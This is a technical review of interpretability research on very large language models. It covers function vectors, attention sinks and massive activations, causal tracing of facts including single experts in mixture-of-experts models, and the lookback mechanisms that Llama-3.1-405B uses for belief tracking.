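A function vector can pass the usual checks without encoding the intended task. These checks are that the model can do the task when given examples, that adding the vector raises accuracy without examples, and perhaps that vectors extracted from two different sets of prompts are similar.

Suppose a researcher extracts a vector for each of three tasks, which are to name the month one, two or three months after a given month. If all three vectors make the model name the next month, accuracy is 100% on the first task and zero on the others. The 33% average looks like partial success, because accuracy without a vector is close to zero. The vectors would probably also be stable across extractions, and the model could still solve all three tasks from examples, because that check does not involve the vectors. The researcher would find the error only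 by counting how often the wrong answers are correct for one of the other tasks. It would also help to report how many different words the examples contain, because ten examples that reuse the same three months give less evidence about the rule than ten different ones.

Todd and colleagues built artificial vectors that only had to promote the same 100 words as the function vector. In GPT-J, the artificial vector scored 4.8% on antonyms, against 48.2% for the real one. On capital cities it scored 58.1% against 83.2%, with a large spread between runs. A vector that only makes capital names more likely can therefore produce many correct answers, perhaps because the country in the prompt determines which capital the model picks. Antonyms or translation would be better tasks than capital cities for showing that a 400B-class model has function vectors.

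Scoring can also understate accuracy. Pham and colleagues examined 41 antonym answers that were scored as wrong, and 26 were synonyms of the expected word or beginnings of a valid antonym, such as "un-". A larger model with a richer vocabulary might produce more such answers, which would lower its measured accuracy.

### Searching 16,128 heads

None of these four studies includes a mixture-of-experts model or any model with more than about 72 billion parameters. The closest evidence for Llama-3.1-405B therefore comes from the 70B model of the same family.

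Following Todd and colleagues' procedure, with 18 tasks and 25 shuffled prompts each, ranking every head in Llama-3.1-405B would take

$$18 \times 25 \times 16{,}128 \approx 7.3 \text{ million runs},$$

compared with about 200,000 for GPT-J. Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues needed an average of 4 hours per task to build a function vector in models of 13 billion parameters or more, on high-end graphics processors. Going from 70 to 405 billion parameters multiplies the number of heads by 3.2 and the cost of each run by 5.8, so the same code would take about 18 times as long, or three days per task. This is probably an underestimate, because their average includes several models much smaller than 70B.

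Most of that computation is unnecessary, however. Patching a head at the last token cannot affect the earlier tokens, because each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. An experimenter can process each shuffled prompt once, store the results, and then recompute only the last token from the patched layer upward. On average, each run would recompute half of the layers for one token, so the 7.3 million runs would take about as much computation as processing 3.6 million tokens normally. The main obstacle is writing intervention code that does this on a model split across many processors.

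Relevance propagation takes even less compute, because it needs one forward and one backward pass per prompt, however many heads there are. Pham and colleagues measured speed-ups of 337 to 803 times over patching full runs, in models with up to 1,024 heads. With 16,128 heads, the speed-up could be around 10,000 times. However, the backward pass needs extra memory.

The number of heads in the vector also has to grow with model size. Todd and colleagues used about 2% of the heads in GPT-J and in Llama 2 70B, which would mean roughly 320 heads at 405B. Using only ten heads, as in GPT-J, would cover 0.06%. The largest vector in Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues' search had 1,024 heads, which would be only 6% of the heads at 405B, while Mistral needed half of its heads for capital cities.

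Testing a task vector takes less compute and makes sense as a first experiment. With 50 test words, trying all 126 layers takes 6,300 runs per task, and the results from models above 13 billion parameters give some reason to expect success. If it worked, the experiment would establish that a single state in the 405B model can hold a task, though it would not show which heads carry that task.

DeepSeek-V3 has only 7,808 heads (128 in each of 61 layers), but adding a function vector, like adding any steering vector, could change which experts the model uses. A task vector replaces the residual stream with a state the model produced on a real prompt, so the next router should pick the same experts as it did on that prompt. If task vectors worked in DeepSeek-V3 and function vectors did not, a change of experts would be one of the first explanations to check. Repeating the function-vector run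 with the choice of experts held fixed would test it.

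## Attention sinks measured at 8B, 70B and 405B

Attention sinks, the tokens that take most of a head's attention, have been measured directly in Llama-3.1-405B, while truth directions, refusal directions and function vectors have been tested only in smaller models. The sink is usually the first token, which in Llama models is the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at the start of every text. A head that puts 90% of its attention on this token has 10% left for the text itself.

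### The share of heads

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, introduced the usual metric. It starts from $A_{i1}^{\ell,k}$, the weight that head $k$ of layer $\ell$ gives to the first token at position $i$. The metric averages this weight over the first $T$ positions and counts the heads whose average exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$a^{\ell,k} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A_{i1}^{\ell,k}, \qquad \mathrm{Sink}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{k=1}^{H} \mathbf{1}\!\left[a^{\ell,k} > \varepsilon\right].$$

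$L$ is the number of layers, $H$ is the number of heads per layer, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A head that gives the first token 0.9 of its attention weight at half of the positions and 0.5 at the rest averages 0.7, so it counts as a sink head at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ but not at 0.8.

Barbero and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.8$ and the first 64 tokens of 170 texts from several domains. The last two columns follow from their result and the number of heads per layer.

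| Model | Heads above the threshold | Per layer, above | Per layer, below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.97% | 14.7 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 73.49% | 47.0 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 78.29% | 100.2 | 27.8 |

The 78.29% reported for the 405B model is the share of its heads that have an attention sink. The paper's introduction instead describes it as almost 80% of the attention going to the first token. Averaged over all heads, the share of attention going to that token could be anywhere from 63% to 96%.

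The trend also depends on the strict threshold. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, Llama-3.1-8B already scores 93.69% (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026, *What Makes Position Zero Special?*), so the larger models can't score much higher. Nearly all heads in the 8B model already favour the first token, and in the larger models more of them do so almost exclusively. Gu and colleagues used 0.3 on five model families and found sinks even in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, but only the Pythia family showed a clear rise with size.

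Gu and colleagues found that the metric also falls as texts get longer, and falls more steeply at high thresholds, so the 405B figure applies only to texts of about 64 tokens.

### Over-mixing and other explanations

Attention heads average over positions, so after many layers, or over a long text, the vectors at different positions could become too similar for the model to tell the tokens apart. Barbero and colleagues call this over-mixing and argue that sinks limit it. They examined one head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. The first token's contribution has the smallest norm, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

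Their theory bounds how strongly a small change in token $i$ can affect the final vector at position $j$:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_j^{L}}{\partial h_i^{0}} \right\rVert \le C^{L} \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar A^{L}_{j,m_{L-1}}\, \bar A^{L-1}_{m_{L-1},m_{L-2}} \cdots \bar A^{1}_{m_1,i}.$$

A path chooses one position $m$ at each intermediate layer, $\bar A$ is the attention weight summed over heads (plus a term for staying at the same position), and $C$ is a constant. More layers and longer texts add paths, and more heads increase each factor. Barbero and colleagues therefore expected stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer contexts. But the actual sensitivity may stay far below this upper limit, which also treats the attention weights as fixed even though changing a token changes them. At most, the limit implies that the share of sink heads rises with model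 size, but not by how much.

The three Llama models do show that rise, but this is weak support, since three numbers in random order would increase one time in six. From 8B to 70B, the number of heads per layer doubles but the number below the threshold stays at 17, which is consistent with a constant amount of mixing per layer. At 405B, the number below the threshold rises to about 28, and the model also has more layers. If this count is a fair proxy for mixing, the 405B model mixes more than the 70B model, and the sinks only partly compensate for its size.

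Depth, width, heads per layer and training all differ across the Llama 3.1 family, so comparing the models cannot isolate the cause of the differences in sink ratio. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-style 7B models from scratch, changing one setting at a time. Varying only the learning rate moved the sink ratio between 18.6% and 51.5%, about as wide a range as from 8B to 405B, although the lowest rate also gave a clearly worse model. Doubling the training data from 100 to 200 billion tokens raised the ratio from 46.0% to 63.3%. Going from 16 to 32 heads raised it by only 4 points. Head size had the largest effect, with the ratio rising from 4.1% at 8 dimensions to 46.0% at 128. However, every Llama 3.1 model has 128 dimensions per head, so head size cannot explain the differences between them.

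The evidence on context length is mixed. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters and found almost no sinks at a context length of 128 tokens but many at longer ones. At 7 billion parameters, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found roughly the same sink ratio for maximum lengths of 256, 1,024 and 4,096. These results are compatible if sinks need some minimum context and then level off. Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the over-mixing explanation. When the training loss covered only positions 1,024 to 4,096, so that the model was never trained to predict from a short text, the sink ratio fell to 13.0%, even though over-mixing should be worst in such a model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly let a head ignore distant tokens when nearby ones matter more.

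In their most direct test of mixing, again on Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a passage about Shakespeare and tracked how far the change spread. It spread much further after they removed the BOS token. But removing a token the model has always seen may disrupt it in other ways. In their own 120-million-parameter models, trained with BOS always in first place, leaving it out raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

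### Massive activations

The first token also stands out in the residual stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, define a massive activation as a single number in the stream that exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, the stream over a short sentence holds about 40,000 numbers, and at most four of them meet this definition. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. In Llama 2 70B, some exceed 15,000. Massive activations occur in a few fixed coordinates, appear in an early layer and stay nearly constant until the last few layers. They occur at the first token and, in some models, also at full stops, newlines or words such as "and".

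Setting these numbers to zero at one layer of Llama 2 7B cut average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their average over many texts changed almost nothing. They therefore act like constants that the model stores at tokens with little meaning of their own.

In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) repeated this kind of intervention on Llama-3.1-405B. They traced the activations to the feed-forward block of one early layer, which multiplies the residual stream by two matrices, combines the results into an intermediate vector and projects it back. At the BOS token, the five largest entries of that vector come from five rows in each matrix. In the 405B model, these rows hold about 0.00004% of the parameters. The table gives average accuracy on five tasks, where guessing would score about 40%.

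| Model | Layer | Intact | Five rows set to zero | All other rows set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2 of 32 | 73.0% | 39.4% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 4 of 80 | 80.1% | 38.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 of 126 | 81.3% | 38.1% | 76.4% |

The result replicates cleanly at 8B, 70B and 405B, with an intervention at each size. Oh and colleagues ran the 405B model in 8-bit form, which clearly did not remove the effect. Scaling by relative depth from the 70B model correctly predicts layer 6 in the 405B model, but scaling from the 8B model predicts layer 8. Since the effect originates in a single layer, someone who had edited only layer 8 would have reported that the 405B model has no weights responsible for the effect.

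Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain how the large numbers produce sinks. For a few coordinates, the early feed-forward block computes approximately $\lambda\,(s \cdot x)^2$, where $x$ is its input, $s$ a fixed direction and $\lambda$ very large. A token whose input lines up with $s$ gets a huge value in all of these coordinates. Each attention block then normalises its input, which shrinks the other coordinates, so the heads receive nearly identical inputs for all such tokens and every head has a stable target.

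The mechanism is common but not necessary. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues added a second normalisation after each block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but the sink ratio barely changed (46.0% to 44.7%). Oh and colleagues found that Gemma 2, which has a similar extra normalisation, tolerates the loss of these weights and has no sinks. Something else about Gemma 2 presumably explains their absence.

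### What makes the first position special

Almost any token becomes a sink if it comes first. Peng and colleagues trace this to the rule that a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The first token therefore attends to itself alone, while every later one receives an average. Suppose the vectors that a head averages have length one and share a common direction $u$:

$$v_i = c\,u + \sqrt{1-c^2}\; s_i,$$

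where the $s_i$ are random and perpendicular to $u$. With attention weights $p_i$, the expected squared length of the average is

$$c^2 + (1-c^2)\sum_i p_i^2.$$

For the first token, the sum of squared attention weights is 1, so the squared length is 1. For a token that spreads its attention evenly over eight positions, the sum is 1/8, and with $c^2 = 0.5$ the expected squared length is 0.56. In Llama-3.1-8B, the measured length after the first layer's attention falls from 0.87 at the first position to 0.66 at the ninth and 0.59 at the sixty-fifth. The next feed-forward blocks amplify this small difference into the huge, fixed vector.

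On this account, the BOS token should hardly matter. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing it lowers the metric at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ only from 93.69% to 89.40%, and from the third layer on the results with and without BOS are almost equal. In Mistral 7B, the metric falls from 87.45% to 1.87%, which Peng and colleagues attribute to a training scheme in which the first token drops out of view. They checked the mechanism on Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and on Mistral 7B. It probably also operates in the 405B model, whose large activations arise from a similar early layer, but nobody seems to have tested that model without BOS.

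Papers still disagree on some details. Like Oh and colleagues, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* finds that massive activations emerge in a single layer, but *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an explanation proposed earlier that year holds for only a few models. The first-token metric can miss sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports secondary sinks that form in later layers, such as layer 16 in Qwen3-8B, but finds none in Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion parameters or fewer.

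### Large models without strong sinks

Sinks may be weak or absent in newer 400B-class models because their designers changed the attention block. Sun, Canziani and colleagues gave each head a gate that can shrink its output depending on the current token. The sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 6.4% with no loss in prediction quality, presumably because the gate can reduce a head's output without a sink. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, uses this kind of gate. It also reports that gating cuts attention on the first token from about 46.7% to 4.8%, but that measurement doesn't appear to come from the 397B model. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists GPT-OSS, MiMo-V2-Flash and LongCat-Flash among the models whose design or training reduces sinks. The Llama 3.1 trend therefore applies to ungated models of similar design, and size alone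 is a poor predictor of a model's sinks.

Attention sinks in mixture-of-experts models involve the router. Oh and colleagues found that Mixtral's router sends the BOS token almost entirely to one expert in the layer where the large activations arise. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Qwen3-30B-A3B. If DeepSeek-V3 works the same way, a steering vector that changes which experts process the first token in the corresponding layer could damage the whole model, whatever behaviour the vector represents. Leaving the first token unsteered avoids this risk.

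### Effects on means, probes and patches

A difference-in-means direction can partly reflect prompt length if the researcher averages over all tokens. Suppose ordinary residual stream vectors have length 10 and the first token's has length 1,000. The first token then adds a vector of length 50 to the average in a 20-token prompt, and one of length 40 in a 25-token prompt. If the two sets of prompts have these lengths, the direction contains a component of length 10 that reflects only the number of tokens. The first token also distorts steering strength. In a 64-token text with the same vector lengths, the average length is about 25, so a researcher who sets $\alpha$ relative to that average steers about 2.5 times too strongly. Leaving out the first token fixes both problems, at least in models that have no massive activations elsewhere.

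The truth-direction experiments read the residual stream at the full stop, and in Llama 2 7B the first full stop is one of the tokens with massive activations. The largest of these activations has a standard deviation of about 140 across texts, hundreds of times the typical size of an ordinary coordinate. A principal component analysis, or a probe on unscaled activations, may pick up this variation instead of truth. Anyone replicating these experiments at 405B should check the largest coordinates at the full stop before fitting anything.

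Only about 3,500 of the 405B model's heads fall below the 0.8 threshold on the sink metric, so a patching search for function-vector heads could start with those and test less than a quarter of the total. Stopping there could miss heads that are idle on average but do something important at a few positions, like the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B. Researchers should also avoid patching a first-token state into another position, since it would probably create a second sink. Gu and colleagues found that when a text repeats one token 64 times, every position acquires massive activations and the sink metric drops to zero in Llama 3 8B.

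Before a long experiment on Llama-3.1-405B, a team can recompute the sink share on 64-token texts and compare it with 78%. A much lower share suggests a problem with the input or the copy of the weights. A missing BOS token is the simplest such problem to catch.

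## Locating where an answer is retrieved: factual recall and belief tracking

Before a language model can write an answer, the answer has to reach the final token position. For a prompt such as "The Louvre is in the city of", the model retrieves the answer from its weights. For a question about a story in the prompt, attention heads can move the answer from an earlier token. Researchers have used activation patching to locate both kinds of retrieval. The work on facts began with models of 1.5 and 6 billion parameters and does not seem to have reached models anywhere near 400 billion. The work on stories probably includes the fullest set of causal experiments on Llama-3.1-405B.

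### Tracing one fact

Causal tracing measures how much of a damaged answer a single internal state can repair. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) sets it out as three runs of the model. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the Louvre prompt, records the probability $P[y]$ of the right answer $y$ ("Paris"), and saves the residual stream at every layer and token. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject tokens, "The Louvre", and records the lower probability $P_*[y]$. The third run keeps the noise but forces one token $i$ at one layer $\ell$ back to its saved clean state. The indirect effect of that state is

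$$\mathrm{IE}(h_i^{\ell}) = P_*[y \mid h_i^{\ell} := h_{i,\text{clean}}^{\ell}] - P_*[y].$$

Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 80% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 45% after the researcher restores one state. The indirect effect is 35 percentage points, half of the 70-point gap. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer shows which states matter. An eight-token prompt needs 384 such runs in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and 1,008 in Llama-3.1-405B, which has 126.

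The noise hides the subject and leaves the rest of the prompt intact. Researchers choose its strength, as they do with a steering vector. Too little noise leaves "Paris" likely, so there is nothing to restore, and too much pushes the model into states that no ordinary text produces. A replication on a larger model would have to recalibrate the noise.

### The subject's last token

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) found the decisive states in the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, which is "Louvre" in the Louvre prompt. The state at that token cannot depend on the later words "is in the city of", so it can hold only general information about the museum, and the model has to pick out the city later.

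Meng and colleagues checked the tracing map by editing models. Their method, ROME, rewrites the weights of one feed-forward block so that the model gives a new answer about one subject. A good edit generalises to other phrasings of the fact and is specific, meaning that answers about similar subjects stay the same. Specificity is hard to achieve. On GPT-J, ordinary fine-tuning installed every new fact but left the model wrong on nearly 90% of the prompts about neighbouring subjects. When Meng and colleagues applied ROME at various layers and tokens, edits generalised best and were most specific at the last subject token in the middle layers, with generalisation highest at layer 18 in GPT-2 XL. Because tracing and editing identified the same location, they concluded that the mid-layer feed-forward blocks store the facts.

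### Editing somewhere else

Many studies validate a localization by editing the component it points to and checking that the behaviour changes. Hase and colleagues object to this practice in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), where they found that tracing results did not predict where editing works. A successful edit doesn't show that edits work better where the localization is stronger, that the component is necessary, or that it is the best one to edit. Suppose tracing gives layer 18 an effect of 0.4 and layer 30 an effect of 0.05. If edits work equally often at both layers, a successful edit at layer 18 doesn't support the localization.

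This may be because an edited block at many different layers can add a vector to the residual stream that is large enough to outweigh the old answer. Tracing instead measures which states carry the information in an unedited model. The dispute matters because causal tracing has become a central framework for both interpretability and knowledge editing, as *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) notes.

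A replication at 405B would therefore have to test separately where editing works and which states carry a fact. By relative depth, layer 18 of 48 corresponds to layer 47 of 126. A successful ROME edit there would not show that Llama-3.1-405B stores its facts at layer 47, and a failed edit would not rule it out. Only causal tracing bears directly on which states carry the fact, and it measures activations, whereas the storage claim is about weights.

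Later accounts give a larger role to attention, which has to carry the information from "Louvre" to the final position. Geva and colleagues (2023) argue that feed-forward blocks first enrich the subject's last token with many attributes of the subject, and attention heads in later layers then extract the requested one. The paper on MEMIT, the successor to ROME, includes a way to separate the two contributions. The researcher restores a clean state but holds the feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values, so any remaining recovery cannot have come from the feed-forward blocks.

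### Facts in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, restoring a whole feed-forward block does not show which of its experts supplied the answer. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, took the tracing down to single experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B. They measured the model's preference for the true answer over a false one,

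$$\Delta = \mathrm{logit}(\text{true}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{false}),$$

where a logit is the score a token gets before the model turns scores into probabilities. They corrupted the subject with noise three times as large as the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, restored one block's clean output at the final token, and called the rise in $\Delta$ the rescue.

The experiment used 256 facts for each model, half to choose a layer and an expert and half to test the choice. It isolated an expert by adding only the difference between its contributions in the clean and noisy runs, while keeping the router's choices fixed.

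| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen layer | 44 of 48 | 19 of 32 |
| Rescue from the whole block | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Rescue from the chosen expert | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Chosen expert minus other active experts | +0.40 | −0.18 |

In Qwen3, one expert out of 128 accounts for about half of the layer's effect. The effect is specific to the fact, since the same expert's contribution from a different fact gave a rescue of −0.03. It is also modest, as the right answer did not become the model's first choice in any of the 128 test cases. In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the other active one, but the pair the router picked beat randomly sampled pairs by 0.30. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model with many small experts can give them narrower roles, but they call this a hypothesis because the two models also differ in nearly everything else. If they are right, single experts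 should also matter in DeepSeek-V3, which has 256 per layer. The experiments on religion experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite suggested otherwise.

These results do not test the 2022 finding, because Lu and colleagues patched only the final token, while Meng and colleagues' decisive states are at the end of the subject. The chosen layers are also at different relative depths, 0.92 and 0.59, which would correspond to layers 56 and 36 of DeepSeek-V3's 61. Some of the facts may not require recall. In Lu and colleagues' example prompt, "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", the model could copy the true answer, "Virginia", from the subject.

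A brief literature search found no causal tracing of facts in a model above 70 billion parameters, though such a test could easily exist in an appendix or under another name. The amount of computation doesn't explain the apparent gap, because tracing a thousand eight-token facts through every layer of Llama-3.1-405B takes about a million runs, far fewer than ranking that model's attention heads for function vectors would take.

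### Two drinks and two lookbacks

For answers that appear in the prompt, the evidence does extend to 405 billion parameters. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) introduces CausalToM, a set of short stories named after "theory of mind", the ability to infer what others believe. In each story, two characters each fill a container. The prompt tells the model to say what one of them believes a container holds, or to answer "unknown" if that character could not know. Some stories also state whether one character can see the other.

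Most smaller models did poorly, so Prakash and colleagues analysed only the three that scored above 80% on both kinds of story. The table shows those three and some of the others.

| Model | Accuracy, no visibility statement | Accuracy, with visibility statement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72% | 31% |
| **Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct** | 96% | 91% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 39% |
| OLMo-2-32B-Instruct | 81% | 68% |
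| **Llama-3-70B-Instruct** | 95% | 92% |
| **Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct** | 88% | 97% |

The usual control is to run the experiment on a small model from the same family, but that is not possible here because the 8B Llama cannot do the task reliably.

In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and the answer is "coffee".

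According to Prakash and colleagues, the model first gives each important word an ordering ID, a label for whether it is the first or second of its kind, whatever the word is. Bob, the bottle and beer are the first character, object and drink, and Carla, the cup and coffee are the second. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui had found such labels in 2024, in a few directions of the residual stream. According to Prakash and colleagues' project page, editing activations along those directions changed which attribute the model linked to which entity.

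The model then uses the labels in two steps that Prakash and colleagues call lookbacks. In a lookback, the model copies one piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to some useful content, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, sits at a later token. An attention head at the later token $t$ builds a query $q_t$ from the pointer, and each earlier token $s$ offers a key $k_s$ built from its address. The attention weight is

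$$\alpha_{t \to s} \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{q_t^\top k_s}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),$$

where $d_k$ is the number of values in a key. If pointer and address match, the head attends to $s$ and brings the payload to $t$.

The binding lookback identifies which drink the question is about. While processing the story, the model stores "second character, second object" at the token "coffee", along with the payload "second drink". The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the final token receives the pointer "second character, second object". This pointer matches what is stored at "coffee", so the final token receives the payload "second drink".

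The answer lookback uses this label, "second drink", as its pointer. The pointer matches the label stored at "coffee", and the payload this time is the word itself.

A toy calculation shows how sharply the first match can concentrate weight on one drink. Suppose a matching character adds 3 to the exponent and a matching object adds another 3. For Carla and the cup, "coffee" scores 6 and "beer" scores 0, so "coffee" gets 99.8% of the weight shared by the two. For Carla and the bottle, each drink scores 3 and the weight splits evenly. The right answer there is "unknown", and the toy model does not explain how a network would produce that word from a tie.

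Prakash and colleagues suggest that this indirect mechanism makes sense because a model reads the story before the question. Storing labelled information at each drink prepares it for whichever question follows. Induction heads are simpler, since they only copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.

### One patch with several possible outcomes

To test this account, Prakash and colleagues wrote it down as a small program, with variables such as "which drink the answer is". They then changed a variable in the program, patched the corresponding activation in the language model, and compared the two outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of cases in which they agree:

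$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\,\text{patched model's output}_i = \text{changed program's output}_i\,\right].$$

If 72 of 80 patched runs give the word that the program predicts, the IIA is 0.90. A patch that merely breaks the model gets a low IIA, because the output has to match the predicted word.

The most telling experiment patches the final token. In the second story, Carla now comes first and fills her cup with tea, and Bob comes second with another new drink. The question is the same, but the right answer is now "tea". The researchers save the state of the final token in this story and write it over the final token in the original one. The outcome depends on what the state contains at that layer.

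| Content of the final token's state | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the answer yet | "coffee" (no change) |
| The names in the question, Carla and the cup | "coffee" (no change) |
| The position of the answer, "first drink" | "beer" |
| A pointer to the word "tea" | Failure, since the original story has no tea |
| The word "tea" itself | "tea" |

The second and fourth rows correspond to what *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh and colleagues, 2025) calls the lexical and reflexive mechanisms, two alternatives to retrieval by position.

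In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, patches between layers 34 and 52 consistently made the model answer "beer". That isn't the correct answer to either story, so it is hard to explain unless the state holds the position of the answer. Patches after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases, so the answer lookback must happen between layers 52 and 56. With 80 cases, the true rate could be as low as about 96%, which is more than high enough here.

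### Earlier steps

Two further experiments locate the binding lookback. The first uses another story with the same words as the original, but with the two sentences about filling containers swapped, so "beer" carries the labels for second place and "coffee" those for first place. The researchers copy the state of each drink from this story onto the same drink in the original. Because the words match, the patch changes only the labels. If the account is right, the question about Carla's cup should then lead to "beer", and this happened most reliably at layers 33 to 38. The patch did nothing in much earlier layers, where the drink tokens do not yet carry the labels.

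The other experiment patches the character and object words, where the ordering IDs first form. Changing an ID there should change both the pointer and the address, so they still match and the answer stays the same. The researchers therefore froze the drink tokens to keep the old address in place and patched only the words that feed the pointer. The answer flipped at layers 20 to 34. Without the freeze, the effect disappeared, as predicted.

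A third lookback appears when the story says Bob can see Carla. Bob then knows about the coffee, so the right answer about his belief changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues patched the sentence about who sees whom, the question, or both, using a story with the opposite statement. Patching the sentence alone worked at layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens alone worked after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, only patching both worked. A pointer in one place and an address in the other would produce this gap, since changing only one creates a mismatch. The content this lookback fetches is less certain, but Prakash and colleagues think it is the ordering ID of the character Bob can see.

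### The 405B replication

Prakash and colleagues repeated the experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct through NDIF, using 80 samples each and 8-bit (INT8) weights. They also repeated them on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Their appendix covers both steps of the basic account and the visibility lookback, including the control without the freeze. They conclude that both models use the same mechanism as Llama-3-70B. The three models come from two families and span a 29-fold range of sizes.

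The replication was feasible partly because the account already specified which token to patch, so only the layer had to vary. One experiment takes 126 × 80, or about 10,000, patched runs. Because the sweep covered every layer, the result also did not depend on converting layer numbers between models.

The appendix plots the 405B layer positions as curves but gives no ranges in its text, so the last column below is a prediction from relative depth, to compare with those curves.

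| Information | Token | Layers in Llama-3-70B | Relative depth | Same depth in Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering IDs of character and object | Character and object words | 20–34 | 0.25–0.43 | 32–54 |
| Address, with the drink's ordering ID | Drink words | 33–38 | 0.41–0.48 | 52–60 |
| Pointer to the right drink | Final token | 34–52 | 0.43–0.65 | 54–82 |
| The drink itself | Final token | After 56 | Above 0.70 | After 88 |

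Small departures from the last column would mean little. On BigToM, an existing benchmark of belief stories, the pointer in the 70B model sat at layers 33 to 51 and the drink's counterpart appeared after layer 59. Changing the dataset therefore moved the last boundary by three layers, or about five on the scale of the 405B model. A switch from pointer to answer at layer 40 or layer 115 would be large enough to count against the idea that the same stages stretch across a model with more layers, though the mechanism could still be the same.

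The 405B model could have failed the test. A larger model might, for example, determine the answer earlier, while it processes the words "Carla" and "cup", and then send the word "coffee" directly to the final token. Patching the final token would then change the answer from "coffee" to "tea" without producing "beer" at any layer in between. The published conclusion implies that the 405B model also has layers where patching produces "beer".

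### How much "the same mechanism" covers

All the patches at 405B replaced the whole residual stream vector at a token. On the 70B model, Prakash and colleagues went further and looked for the part of the vector that holds the label. They computed the main directions of variation $v_k$ in the activations (the singular vectors) and trained a mask $m$ of zeros and ones that selects a few of them. With $h_o$ for the state in the original story and $h_c$ for the state in the second story, the patch becomes

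$$h' = h_o + \sum_k m_k \left(v_k \cdot (h_c - h_o)\right) v_k.$$

In the 70B model, this smaller patch had the same effect as the full one, so the selected directions are enough to carry the label. Training the mask takes repeated backward passes through the network for each layer and token studied, and Prakash and colleagues lacked the compute to run these tests at 405B. The evidence at 405B is therefore consistent with a label carried in a few directions or spread over thousands.

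The analysis of attention heads depended on the same directions. In the 70B model, Prakash and colleagues measured how strongly each head's query matrix reads from the pointer's subspace and found the best matches in later layers. Nobody can repeat this on the 405B model until someone finds the subspace in that model, so it is unknown which of its heads perform the lookbacks.

In Llama-3-70B, the final token held the answer's ordering ID at nearly the same layers on both CausalToM and BigToM, but in significantly different subspaces. Prakash and colleagues do not explain the difference. A direction found on one set of stories would probably miss the same information in another, which matters to anyone who wants to monitor or edit a model's beliefs about a character. Given this variation within one model, finding the same sequence of steps at 405B is no reason to expect measurements from the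 70B model's activation space to carry over.

The stories also cover an easy case, with only two characters. An ordering ID has to distinguish only "first" from "second", and any label with two values could do that. According to *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026), Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that retrieval by position becomes noisy in the middle of long lists, where the lexical and reflexive mechanisms take over. A two-item list has no middle, so the stories could not have revealed this at any model size.

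*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* argues that the label in the question's state counts stated facts rather than the entities mentioned. In CausalToM the two counts always agree, because each character takes part in exactly one fact. They would differ if Bob filled two containers before Carla filled one. Carla would then be the second character but appear in the third fact, so a patching experiment could show which number the 405B model uses.

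The label might instead encode roughly how far into the text the drink appears. The final-token experiment on CausalToM cannot easily exclude this, because the first drink appears at almost the same place in stories built from one template. The BigToM version used two stories from entirely different examples, and the patched 70B model still switched to the other answer in its own story. This is evidence that the label encodes order rather than distance, but Prakash and colleagues report the BigToM experiments only for the 70B model.

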